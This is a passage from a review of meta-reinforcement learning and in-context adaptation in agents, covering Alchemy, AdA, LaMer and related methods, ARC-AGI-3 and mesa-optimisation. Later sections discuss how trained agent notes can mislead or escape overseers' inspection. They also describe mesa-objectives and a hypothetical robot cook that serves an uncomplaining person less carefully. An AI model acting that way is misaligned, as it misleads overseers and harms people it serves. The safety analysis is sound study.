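After about 4.4 million training trials, the transformer agent's score was only about 8% of the way from the random player's to the ideal observer's. The symbolic version of the task replaced the images with a list of stones and potions and removed the need to move around. Training on this version for a billion trials gave no better result, so neither vision nor motor control was the main obstacle.

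Wang, King and colleagues then analysed the transformer agent's behaviour. The ideal observer used fewer potions in the last episode than in the first, because by then it knew the chemistry, whereas the agent used about the same number in both. The agent's actions had revealed enough for an ideal observer watching them to work out the chemistry, but the agent did not use this information. A model that ignores the opposite pairs also fitted the agent's choices better than one that exploits them.

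Next, the researchers gave the agent different kinds of help to see which removed the problem. When its input included the true chemistry, its score in the symbolic game rose almost to the ideal observer's. A list of the chemistries still possible given the evidence helped nearly as much, and with it the agent began to save potions and to exploit the pairs. In the 3D game, both kinds of help made less difference until the researchers also supplied the symbolic description of what was on the table. The agent could plan once it knew the chemistry, but it had trouble connecting that knowledge to what it saw.

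Adding a task during training helped the agent without giving it extra information at test time. The agent had to report how many stones and potions of each kind were present and, in some versions, what the chemistry was. In the symbolic game, its scores then approached the ideal observer's. So the network could infer and use the chemistry, but it had not learned to do so when trained on reward alone. Kuo and colleagues later saw a similar benefit from a prediction objective in smaller tasks.

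The Alchemy team analysed only the transformer agent in depth, and the results describe agents of 2021, but the method is still useful. Because the benchmark had both an ideal observer and a random player for comparison, the researchers could tell real inference from lucky dipping, which they could not have done from a raw score of 156 alone.

### The Adaptive Agent

Two years later, a larger DeepMind team reported adaptation at a scale that had seemed far off after Alchemy's results. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world whose hidden rules were inspired by Alchemy.

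**Tasks.** Each task combines a world, meaning the terrain and the objects in it, with a game. The game has a goal, which AdA receives in coded form, and a set of rules for changing objects. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The game can hide a whole rule, an object in it, or the condition that triggers it, so the agent has to experiment. Some combinations destroy objects the agent needs, which makes the rest of the episode a dead end. XLand 2.0 can express over 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the main single-player agent trained on a pool of 25 billion. Each episode lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and each trial had one to six episodes. (Bauer and colleagues use the words "trial" and "episode" the other way round.)

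For memory, AdA used a transformer that stores activations from earlier steps. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt in this world, but adding attention over its past states recovered most of the transformer's performance.

**Curriculum.** Most tasks drawn at random are too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything, so two methods were used to select better ones. The first compared the agent's scores on a new task with those of a policy that does nothing, and kept the task only if the scores met certain conditions. The second kept an archive of the tasks on which the agent seemed furthest from its best possible score, judged by the last episode of the trial, and trained the agent only on those. Both beat random selection by a wide margin, and the archive worked better when trials had many episodes. The archived tasks also grew more complex during training, although nobody had programmed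 them to.

**Distillation.** For the first four billion steps, AdA also trained to match the action probabilities of a smaller, already trained agent, its teacher. A transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million without this start, but clearly better with it. Even a student the same size as its teacher benefited, given the same total amount of experience. Bauer and colleagues suspect that agents trained from scratch pick up poor internal representations early and never quite lose them.

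AdA's score rose with more episodes on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution. Its first-episode scores matched those of an agent trained only on single episodes, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempts worse.

The researchers designed 30 tasks by hand and used them to compare AdA with human players. Both improved over successive episodes, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the players' did, especially early on. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so comparing rates of improvement is fairer than comparing scores. The phrase "human timescale" applies only to the inner adaptation. Outer training ran for 100 billion steps, or at least a century of continuous play.

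People solved one task that requires using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA did not. Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA seems to have the same problem as the coin agent, in that its prior gives almost no weight to the needed answer.

Three kinds of scaling improved AdA's results:

| What increased | Range | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
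| Transformer size | 6 to 265 million parameters | Higher, with the largest gains after several episodes |
| Memory | About 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher, even when the whole trial already fitted in a shorter memory |
| Training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | Higher, with a bigger gain for the larger model |

All three helped most on the tasks where scores were lowest. Bauer and colleagues ran each of these comparisons from a single random starting point, because they had seen little variation between runs. The settings also differed between comparisons, so the gains can't simply be added.

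In longer trials, agents trained on up to six episodes stopped improving after 13 episodes. Agents trained on up to 24 episodes, with a longer memory, kept improving over trials of more than half an hour. A longer memory alone did not help, because the agent had never trained to use it. Similarly, enlarging the memory of a robot trained on single days would not be enough to make it keep learning for a month.

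AdA could also learn from demonstrations, although its training included none. In one test, a copy of AdA with extra training on the tasks controlled the body for the first episode while AdA observed. AdA then scored higher than it did without the demonstration, though lower than the demonstrator. Demonstrations by people sometimes helped a great deal, but they did not make up for gaps in the task distribution.

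Bauer and colleagues describe AdA's early behaviour as "hypothesis-driven exploration". It tries combinations of objects until one works, then repeats that one more efficiently. The phrase calls for care, because the transformer agent in Alchemy also tried many combinations. AdA clearly used what it found, because its scores rose. But the researchers measured those scores against a version of AdA with extra training on the test tasks, so the results don't show how close AdA's experiments came to the best possible ones.

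### A general rule or a wide repertoire?

Bauer and colleagues call what AdA learned a general in-context learning algorithm. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual argument for such claims. Agents with fixed weights keep improving as their context grows, even on tasks that differ from those in training. According to the paper, the only plausible explanation seems to be that the network carries out some form of reinforcement learning while computing its actions.

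But an agent with a large stock of familiar tasks would improve in the same way, because each new observation rules some of them out. Picking one of 25 billion equally likely tasks takes about 35 bits of evidence, and a few minutes of play can supply that. The agent could also store common pieces, such as "bring these two objects together" or "avoid that pair", and combine them instead of storing each task whole.

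*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) points out that training on many similar tasks can produce a specialised solution, which handles new tasks only if they come from the same distribution. The variety of training tasks therefore matters as well as their number. AdA's 25 billion tasks came from pairing 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, all written in the same language of goals and rules.

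This dispute is partly about words. The ideal learner for any training distribution is itself a repertoire of tasks, and it shifts weight from one task to another as evidence comes in. If the repertoire includes every possible bias of a coin, the learner becomes a counting rule that anyone would call general, at least for coins. The two views make different predictions only when no task in the repertoire fits the evidence.

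The evidence from such cases is mixed. AdA's failure with the tool suggests that it relies on a repertoire, but its use of demonstrations suggests something more flexible. The training method also matters. In Laskin and colleagues' game with odd and even levers, a transformer trained to imitate a general-purpose algorithm coped with the switch, but the RL² agent did not.

Copying also has limits. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) report in *Vintix II* that Algorithm Distillation generalised poorly to unseen tasks when earlier researchers scaled it up to many domains. Polubarov's team instead extended the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict good actions, to hundreds of varied tasks and found clear gains on held-out ones. This is progress on generalisation, but a broader repertoire of learned behaviours would also produce gains.

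To separate the two views, a test must include a task on which they predict different behaviour. This is easy with coins. A network trained on coins with biases up to 0.7 can be shown 90 heads in 100 flips. The ideal learner for the training coins would then put the probability of heads on the next flip at about 0.69, while a general counting rule would put it at 0.89.

For an agent like AdA, no formula gives the two predictions, but developers could get close to the same test:

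1. Remove one kind of rule from training altogether, for instance every task in which one object moves another. Keep the controls, objects and goals familiar, so that a failure can't be due to clumsy handling.
2. Train a second agent in the same way but with those tasks included, as a ceiling. Use a copy of the first agent with its memory erased at every step as a floor.
3. Test all of them on the missing kind of rule, in trials long enough for the scores to level off.
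4. Repeat with rules that are less and less like those in training.

On an unfamiliar task, an agent that has only learned a repertoire of strategies should level off at the reward its closest strategy gets, while an agent that has learned a general rule should keep improving toward the best achievable reward. Agents will probably differ in how far a task can be from their training tasks before they stop improving. Knowing that distance would still help someone decide where to deploy an agent.

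The test also needs to confirm that the agent improves because of what its history contains. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, propose giving the agent the same current observation with different histories and checking whether its choice changes in the direction each history supports.

### When the task changes during deployment

The four tests above all keep the task fixed during a trial. In a real kitchen, somebody may replace the hob in the third week. Run and Ding's survey is about agents whose weights are fixed and whose memory contains evidence from before and after such a change.

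Their central idea is that evidence can expire. A piece of evidence c in the agent's context C is valid if the agent makes better decisions with it than without it:

value of c = E[Q(s, a | C) − Q(s, a | C without c)]

Here Q is the expected future reward from taking action a in state s under the rules that apply now, and the agent chooses a using the context shown. A positive value means the evidence helps, and a negative one means it misleads. Whether evidence helps doesn't depend only on its age. What the robot learned about the old hob becomes valid again if the owner reinstalls it, and a success from this morning can mislead if the owner's instructions changed at noon.

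Two simple memory policies show the difficulty. Suppose a lever has paid 90 times in 100 pulls when its payout rate drops to 10%, and a second lever is known to pay half the time. An agent that averages over all its pulls needs about 100 more before its estimate for the first lever falls to 50%. An agent that uses only the last 20 pulls needs about 10. But the short memory is unreliable when nothing has changed. If the first lever had always paid 60%, the last 20 pulls would make it look worse than the second about 13% of the time, compared with about 2% for the last 100. If the lever that dropped to 10% later returned to 90%, the agent with the short memory would also have to learn that from scratch.

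Run and Ding therefore argue that a claim about an agent's memory needs at least two tests, one in which the agent should stop using old evidence and one in which it should use that evidence again. They also recommend stating what changes, how the change unfolds, and how visible it is. An agent that copes with an announced change may only be reading the announcement, so its success is poor evidence that it would cope with a fault it must notice from its own results.

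Average reward can hide the failures that matter most here. Take an agent that earns 0.9 per step for 900 steps, then only 0.1 for the 100 steps after a change. Its average is 0.82, the same as that of an agent that earns 0.82 throughout and isn't disturbed at all. One of the alternatives in the survey is recovery time, which is the number of steps after a change until the agent's average reward over a short window reaches a chosen share of the best possible, such as 90%. Another is stale-context sensitivity:

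score with valid context − score with the same context plus outdated evidence

A large difference means that old evidence can still mislead the agent. To find the cause, a developer can run the agent with its full history, with only recent history, and with history that starts exactly at the change. If the agent succeeds only in the last case, it can handle the new task but has trouble disregarding the old evidence.

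Long memories and stored experience carry particular risks when a task changes. A system that retrieves past episodes because they look similar or earned a high reward may bring back a strategy that no longer works. Changed controls are especially awkward because the records look the same even though the recorded actions now have different effects, as when a new hob's dial turns the other way.

Run and Ding suggest asking whether the training data contain cases where previously useful evidence becomes invalid, and whether the agent gains by changing its behaviour in response. Variety across tasks isn't enough, because each trial can still be consistent from start to finish. AdA, for example, trained on billions of tasks, but the rules stayed the same throughout each trial.

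The survey is mainly a set of distinctions and proposed tests. Run and Ding say the field still has no shared standard for reporting results. Many existing environments would need only modest changes to run these tests. For example, they suggest switching the hidden chemistry in Alchemy partway through a trial, or bringing back an earlier one.

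## Training language-model agents to learn across attempts

Most of the agents described so far began outer training with random weights, so their prior about a new task came almost entirely from their training tasks. A language-model agent starts from a model already trained on a vast amount of text, so it may have learned what a maze is before it first has to navigate one. This helps it learn, but the developer no longer chooses its whole prior.

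### From activations to a written history

In RL², a recurrent network's activations store what the agent has learned and persist from one episode to the next. A language model reads its history as text, so its context window can store this information instead. When an attempt fails, the program running the agent keeps the transcript in the context and restarts the task.

Transcripts can be long, so many developers also ask the model to write a reflection, a short note on what went wrong and what to try next. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) lists other forms of memory, including extracted insights and reusable workflows. With all of them, the agent adapts through its context or an external store while its weights stay the same.

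Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, built a training method called LaMer on this scheme. As in RL², rewards from later attempts give credit to earlier exploration. An action at step t of attempt n gets credit for

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σ γᵐ⁻ⁿ g₀⁽ᵐ⁾, summed over all later attempts m

Here gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the reward from step t to the end of the current attempt, and g₀⁽ᵐ⁾ is the reward for the whole of attempt m. The discount γ applies once per attempt, however many steps the attempt takes. Jiang and colleagues set γ to 0.6, allowed three attempts per trial, and ended the trial at the first success. For an action in the first attempt, a success in the second is therefore worth 0.6 and a success in the third 0.36. Training also credits each reflection based on the reward in the next attempt.

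### What LaMer gained and what it gave up

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three text environments. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. In MineSweeper, it has to open every safe cell on a board with hidden mines. In Webshop, it has to find and buy a product that matches a description.

The strongest ordinary baseline used GiGPO, the same optimisation algorithm as LaMer, but treated every attempt as independent. For each task, the baseline made 24 attempts, while LaMer ran eight trials of up to three attempts. This kept the number of trajectories equal, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another.

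| Success rate | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, first attempt | 41.6% | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary training, within three attempts | 44.1% | 55.1% | 75.2% |
| LaMer, first attempt | 42.4% | 44.1% | 67.8% |
| LaMer, within three attempts | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Within three attempts, LaMer's advantage was 11.8 percentage points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract gives 11, 14 and 19, which swaps the last two.) When Jiang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to reflect after each failure, without training it, the model solved 12.1%, 9.8% and 3.5% of the tasks within three attempts, close to its results without reflections.

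The ordinary agent gained little from extra attempts because it tended to fail again on the same boards. If each attempt at MineSweeper had an independent 52% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 89% of the time, but the agent reached only 55.1%.

LaMer did worse than the ordinary agent on the first attempt in two of the three environments. Its objective allows this if later attempts improve enough. If we count each success as 1 and ignore the discount within attempts, LaMer's MineSweeper results score 0.60 under that objective and the ordinary agent's score 0.54. With γ below about 0.36, the ordinary agent would score higher. The first-attempt score matters more for uses such as shopping with real money, where the agent may place a wrong order on its first attempt and the shop can't be reset as Webshop can.

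LaMer's attempts were also more varied than the ordinary agent's, and variety alone makes it more likely that one of three attempts succeeds. Running the trained agent with its memory erased between attempts would show how much of the gain comes from learning across attempts. Sokoban is unusual because the whole board is visible from the start, so a failed attempt reveals no hidden fact, but it can expose a mistake in the model's plan.

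Jiang and colleagues then tested both agents on harder boards, with more boxes or mines. Both got worse, but LaMer stayed ahead at every level, by 10 points on the hardest Sokoban boards and 5 on the hardest MineSweeper boards. To test the agents on unfamiliar tasks, they used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, training on four types of chore and holding out two. On cooling an object and putting it away, LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. On finding and placing two objects, the rates were 50.2% and 36.0%.

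The held-out chores shared rooms, objects and commands with the training chores, which included heating an object and putting it away. The held-out chores are closer to new combinations of familiar steps than to new kinds of rule. Jiang and colleagues claim only that the training generalises to harder versions of the same environments and to relatively similar ones.

### Which attempts should count

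Later methods kept LaMer's basic scheme but changed what outer training rewards.

| Method | What it rewards | What the agent carries forward |
|---|---|---|
| LaMer | Success, discounted for each further attempt | Transcripts and reflections |
| MAGE | Improvement over the previous attempt | Reflections |
| ORBIT | The number of successes in three attempts | The full transcript |
| Connect the Dots | The average reward on the current and later tasks | One written hint |

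**MAGE.** Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, wanted an agent that would also learn to exploit an opponent's habits. If R(n) is the reward for attempt n, their method scores that attempt as R(n) − R(n − 1), with R(0) = 0. Over three attempts the scores add up to

R(1) + [R(2) − R(1)] + [R(3) − R(2)] = R(3)

so only the last attempt counts. In practice, MAGE also uses a discount of 0.6 between attempts, which prevents the terms from cancelling completely. By the published formula, a success in the first attempt keeps 40% of its value for the actions that led to it. Even so, MAGE makes early failures much cheaper than LaMer does.

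For games with opponents, MAGE trains the agent against a pool of players with different strategies, without identifying which one it faces. It adjusts the training signal separately for each opponent because some are much easier to beat than others.

| Success rate in the MAGE experiments | MAGE | LaMer | Ordinary training (GiGPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webshop | 100% | 70.3% | 79.7% |
| Sokoban | 77.3% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
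| ALFWorld | 91.4% | 89.8% | 88.3% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 67.2% | 60.2% | 41.4% |
| Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker | 65.6% | 59.4% | 65.6% |

In these results, LaMer did worse than ordinary training on Webshop and Sokoban, the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues found, so the ranking may depend on the setup. For instance, MAGE's developers let the model reason at length before acting, while LaMer's did not. MAGE's developers describe the scores as those of the "final episode", but MAGE reached 100% on Webshop only by the fifth attempt, and its ALFWorld figure covers ten attempts. The measure also counts a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so it can't show an agent getting worse. Scores on the first attempt were much lower, at 66.4% on Webshop and 40.6% on Sokoban.

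**ORBIT.** In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put more weight on unfamiliar tasks. They trained models on five games, including Wordle, Blackjack and Minesweeper, and tested them on two others, an unknown maze to navigate and Mastermind, in which the player deduces a hidden code. The agent kept its full transcript and wrote no reflections, which isolated the effect of training across attempts. The context held 32,768 tokens, enough for three attempts.

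After this training, Qwen3-14B roughly matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model, on average across the two unseen games, and did much better than models with ordinary training. Larger models gained more. The maze and Mastermind have different rules from the training games, so these results are better evidence of general adaptation than LaMer's results on held-out chores. But two games are a small sample, and most of the training games, like the test games, require the player to use feedback to deduce something hidden.

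ORBIT's reward ignores partial progress and gives one point for each success. According to Lin and colleagues, this prevents the agent from collecting partial rewards without finishing the task and keeps games with large scores from dominating training. The reward also treats all failures alike, so the agent has no reason to prefer a harmless failure to a destructive one.

*Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stream of different tasks in the same environment instead of repeated attempts at one task. After each task, the model rewrites a hint about the environment, which then becomes part of its instructions. In one test, the model crosses a frozen lake with holes in it, using four buttons labelled A to D. Each environment assigns the buttons to directions at random. The map changes between tasks but the buttons' directions stay the same, so a good hint records what each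 button does.

Training Qwen3-8B on streams of four such tasks raised the average reward from 0.18 to 0.45 on the first task and from 0.28 to 0.76 on the fourth. An agent can't do much better than 0.45 on the first task, because it may fall into a hole before it has worked out the buttons. The gain from the first task to the fourth, which better reflects adaptation, grew from 0.10 to 0.31. The pattern held on larger maps and in streams of eight tasks.

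Transfer to other kinds of environment was less clear. The lake-trained model improved at computer-terminal tasks, but it did no better on later tasks in a stream than on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues note that the tasks in a stream had little in common, so the model had probably become better at each task separately.

They also trained Qwen3.6-27B on three simulated science and engineering problems, such as finding the equation that governs a system from samples of its behaviour. The trained model clearly beat the newer Qwen3.8-27B and came close to Qwen3.8-Max. However, its training problems came from the same three domains, and the researchers limited the other models' reasoning to avoid very long answers. Before training, Qwen3.6-27B did worse on later route-finding tasks than on the first, so its own notes may have lowered its performance.

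### Is one score for the whole trial too coarse?

Chen and colleagues criticise how ORBIT assigns credit. ORBIT runs several trials on the same task, adds up the successes in each, and compares the totals. Every action in a trial then gets the same credit. They argue that this limits how long a sequence can be before training stops working, and report that the method failed in their early experiments on the frozen lake.

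A small example shows the problem. Suppose one trial of four tasks earns 0, 1, 1, 0, and another earns 1, 0, 0, 1. Both total 2, so if these are the only trials in the comparison, ORBIT's update finds nothing to learn from them. Connect the Dots instead compares the average reward from each position onward:

| Position | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Task 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
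| Task 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Task 4 | 0 | 1 |

Training can now reinforce the actions taken on task 2 in the first trial and on task 4 in the second. Each hint also gets credit based on results in the tasks that follow it. This finer comparison is still an estimate, since the two agents may have reached task 2 with different knowledge.

Lin and colleagues offer a partial defence by citing the developers of the language model Kimi k1.5, who found that removing step-by-step credit encouraged the model to explore and recover from its own mistakes. The defence is partial because that finding concerned reasoning within one answer. In a survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all reinforcement learning for language models calculates credit from complete outcomes, although alternatives exist. Connect the Dots does too, but it credits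 different outcomes to each action than ORBIT does.

The argument for assigning credit more finely is sound, but there is little evidence that coarse credit fails. ORBIT worked with three attempts, and another project improved performance with a single total reward over ten tasks.

### Testing whether experience carries over

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) introduces seven text games in which successive tasks share a hidden pattern that the researchers choose. In one game, the agent must guess a number between 1 and 1,000, and after each guess it learns whether the target is higher or lower. The target appears to be random but always comes from a small set, such as 137 and 793. Halving the range each time takes up to ten guesses, but an agent that notices the pattern can finish in one or two.

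Because the researchers know the pattern, they can tell whether an agent failed to find it or failed to use it. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a hint that a pattern existed, the models often started each task from scratch. With a vague hint, they sometimes found the pattern but did not act on it. Even a full description of the pattern sometimes lowered their scores, because the models applied it too rigidly and broke the rules of the game.

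To separate exploration from exploitation, Mittal and colleagues let one agent play the first K of ten tasks and then gave its full history to another agent, which played the rest. If R(A→B) is the reward on the remaining tasks when A hands over to B, then for two agents A and B and a fixed partner C,

exploration advantage of B = R(B→C) − R(A→C)

exploitation advantage of B = R(C→B) − R(C→A)

In the first line, the same agent finishes both runs, so any difference comes from the history it was given. Different agents finish the runs in the second line, but both are given a history from the same explorer, so any difference comes from how they use it.

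The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on streams of ten related tasks and another on single tasks. In the number game, the stream-trained agent's exploration advantage ranged from 0.7% to 17.4%, depending on the handover point and the partner. Its exploitation advantage ranged from 13% to 30%. Most of its improvement in this game came from making better use of what it had seen, but the balance differed in other games.

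Across six games, stream training raised total reward by an average of 39% over single-task training. In the number game, the stream-trained agent's reward rose by 75% from the first task to the last, while the single-task agent's fell by 11%. On hidden patterns absent from training, stream training's average advantage in total reward was 26%.

Entirely new games were harder. Agents that trained on three games and then played a fourth beat the untrained model by an average of 14%. On the number game, however, the agent's reward fell by 9% from the first task to the last. The agent had become better at guessing numbers but had not learned to improve from one task to the next, so a higher total reward is weak evidence that the ability to adapt carried over to the new game.

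Models that were told during training only whether they had succeeded performed more reliably under varied test conditions than models that were shown the correct answer after every task. This may be because models that are shown the answer have less need to look for evidence.

### Unknown games: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptation with games that come without instructions. The agent must find out what its actions do, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark came out, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%.

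Scores have since risen sharply. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two record results from different harnesses. A harness is the program that connects the model to the game and controls what the model remembers. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize calls opaque, and condenses long histories.

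| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. The gap between them reflects how the model's memory works during a game and doesn't measure progress over time. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with that finding.

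Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This makes it hard to argue that language models in general cannot adapt to unknown games, and newer models may not share the failures of LatentGym's three older models.

The scores don't show how Astra acquired the skill. It could have come from training across repeated attempts, from practice on similar games or from general training in reasoning, so a developer can't credit the result to meta-reinforcement learning without information about Astra's training. The scores also don't show how Astra would adapt to tasks less like these games.

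### Reading the agent's memory

Text memory is easier for an overseer to inspect and edit than recurrent activations. If the frozen-lake agent writes that button A means "up", a person can check, correct or delete that note. A recurrent network would spread the same fact across a list of numbers. Chen and colleagues add that a language model, unlike a recurrent network, can write more when there is more to remember and can reason before it writes.

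Text also lets a reviewer look for the moment when an agent went wrong. To analyze GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and compared the models' actions with their written reasoning.

But the text may leave out much of what drives the agent's behaviour. If the full transcript stays in the context, the model can respond to details in it that the reflection never mentions. LaMer's default setup has this problem. Jiang and colleagues also trained versions that kept only one kind of memory:

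| What the agent carried between attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts only | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Reflections only | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| Both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

The version with only reflections performed best in all three environments and was also the easiest to inspect. Jiang and colleagues suggest that short notes give the model clearer guidance. In these small games, a developer could remove the transcripts without losing performance.

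Astra's results point in the opposite direction. At high reasoning effort, it scored 54.8% when it carried forward the notes it chose to keep and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its reasoning. The two harnesses differ in other ways too, but the notes evidently did not contain everything the model could use. The higher-scoring setup was also harder for a tester to inspect.

Training can make notes harder to understand. LaMer rewards a reflection when the next attempt goes well, whether or not a person can follow it, so a vague or misleading note could earn full credit if it happened to prompt the right actions. Astra invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of a game and planning its moves. ARC Prize treats this as a sign of skill, and its analysts could recognise what the shorthand was for, but an overseer still has to decode it before checking it.

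A model may also write a clear note and then make little use of it. In a LatentGym task with a range from 365 to 10,365, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that all nine earlier targets had fallen between 1,461 and 2,278. It then guessed 5,365, the middle of the full range, and continued with its usual search. Someone who had read only the note would have expected a different guess. The note showed what the model could report, but how the model used that information depended on its weights and its activations while reading.

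A developer can test how much a note matters by changing it. Suppose the note says that pressing A moves the agent up, and the developer changes "up" to "down". If the agent still presses A to go up, it isn't relying on the note. The developer can also reword the note without changing its meaning. If performance drops, the original wording conveyed something a reader would miss. These tests work best when the agent has no transcript that contains the original information.

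Some newer agents store lessons in their weights as well as in text. *ReTTT* (2026) describes a language-model agent that writes and revises lessons during a task and trains its own weights on them. This raised success rates by up to 12.14 percentage points over training on raw transcripts. The updated model also writes the later lessons, which added 7.14 points in one comparison. An overseer can still read each lesson, but deleting the text no longer removes what the agent learned from it.

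## Judging whether the agent contains an optimiser of its own

An overseer who can read everything an agent remembers still can't tell from that alone how the network turns those memories into actions. The network might apply a fixed habit to each kind of situation, or it might compare several plans and choose the one that scores best by some standard. In an unfamiliar kitchen, a habit that doesn't fit will usually produce clumsy behaviour, while a planner may find an effective plan that its developers never saw in training and would not have wanted.

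### What counts as an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. When it trains a model, it is called the base optimiser, and the objective it optimises is called the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually expected return.

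A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is an optimiser. Its mesa-objective is the standard it uses to compare options. Unlike the base objective, which developers write, the mesa-objective is whatever standard happened to give good results in training. The term "mesa-optimiser" implies only that the network as a whole runs a search, not that it contains a second agent.

Good results alone don't make something an optimiser. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't compare ways of doing so. An observer could still describe the cap as pursuing a goal. Hubinger and colleagues call a goal inferred from behaviour a behavioural objective, and an agent can have one without having a mesa-objective.

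A deliberately designed meta-learner may or may not be a mesa-optimiser. In MAML, people wrote both the outer and inner learning processes, so the inner optimiser is expected. The developers of an RL² agent intend the network to adapt but let outer training determine how. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as meta-learning that attempts to make use of mesa-optimisation. In 2019 they considered the two original RL² papers the closest existing research to producing mesa-optimisers, but they did not claim to have found a search inside either network. They noted that nobody had a formal specification of optimisation, which a program would need to check a network for it.

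### How one stream of data can act as many tasks

Developers can also end up with an adaptive agent when they never set out to build one. Ortega and colleagues call this spontaneous meta-learning. They consider a learner with a finite number of memory states that reads a single endless stream of observations:

xₜ = h(zₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, mₜ)

zₜ₊₁ = g(zₜ)

Here z is the hidden state of the process that produces the stream, x is the observation, and m is the learner's memory state. The stream never ends but the learner has finitely many memory states, so it must return to at least one of them, m*, infinitely often.

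If we cut the stream at every return to m*, each piece starts from the same memory state, just as each RL² trial starts from a cleared memory. But the source may be in a different hidden state each time, and that state serves as the hidden task. Training f on a long enough stretch of the stream therefore means training it on many short trials, although nobody divided the data into tasks.

Suppose the stream repeats S, 1, 1, S, 0, 0 forever, and the learner remembers only what it has seen since the last S. Its memory then has five states, and every S returns it to the same one. In that state it can't tell whether ones or zeros come next, so its best prediction is 50% for each. Once it sees the first symbol after S, it can predict that the same symbol will follow, which is inner adaptation in a trial of two symbols. A learner with six well-chosen memory states could track its exact place in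 the stream and would have nothing to infer, which is why the argument concerns learners with limited memory.

The argument proves that such a stream can be divided into trials, but not that a learner will benefit from them. The trials may have too little in common for adaptation to help. The stream also fixes their order, whereas RL² draws its tasks independently. The division assumes a fixed f, but every training update changes f and may change which memory states recur. Ortega and colleagues also assume throughout their analysis that training finds the best solution, which they call a very strong assumption.

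The argument also doesn't show that the learner searches. In the six-symbol example, a table with five entries is enough without searching. Under the 2019 definition, treating a learning algorithm as a kind of search needs separate evidence, though some people treat every learning algorithm this way to connect spontaneous meta-learning to mesa-optimisation.

Ortega and colleagues flagged a safety problem that doesn't depend on search. Developers who design a task distribution can decide what the agent will learn to infer. But when an agent learns from a single stream, the trial boundaries depend on its own memory, and the hidden tasks are whatever varies in the stream. A robot cook that trains continuously in one household might learn to infer from small cues which family member is at home, and cook less carefully for the one who never complains. Developers wouldn't have tested for this because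 they wouldn't have listed it as a task.

### Dopamine as the outer trainer

The idea that one learning process can produce another became widely known through a theory of the brain proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018). In the standard account, the brain chemical dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, which strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. But activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, also tracks recent choices, rewards and the value of each option. In the theory, the dopamine-driven changes to connections are the outer training, and the changing activity of the prefrontal network is the inner adaptation.

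The researchers tested whether an LSTM agent could reproduce six groups of findings from people and animals. In one task, payout rates alternated between stable periods and periods of frequent change. With its weights frozen, the network adjusted its choices more after each new result when payout rates were changing, as people do. About 37% of its units tracked how changeable the payout rates were. The inner learning procedure differed from the outer one, since the learning rates implied by the network's choices were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train its weights.

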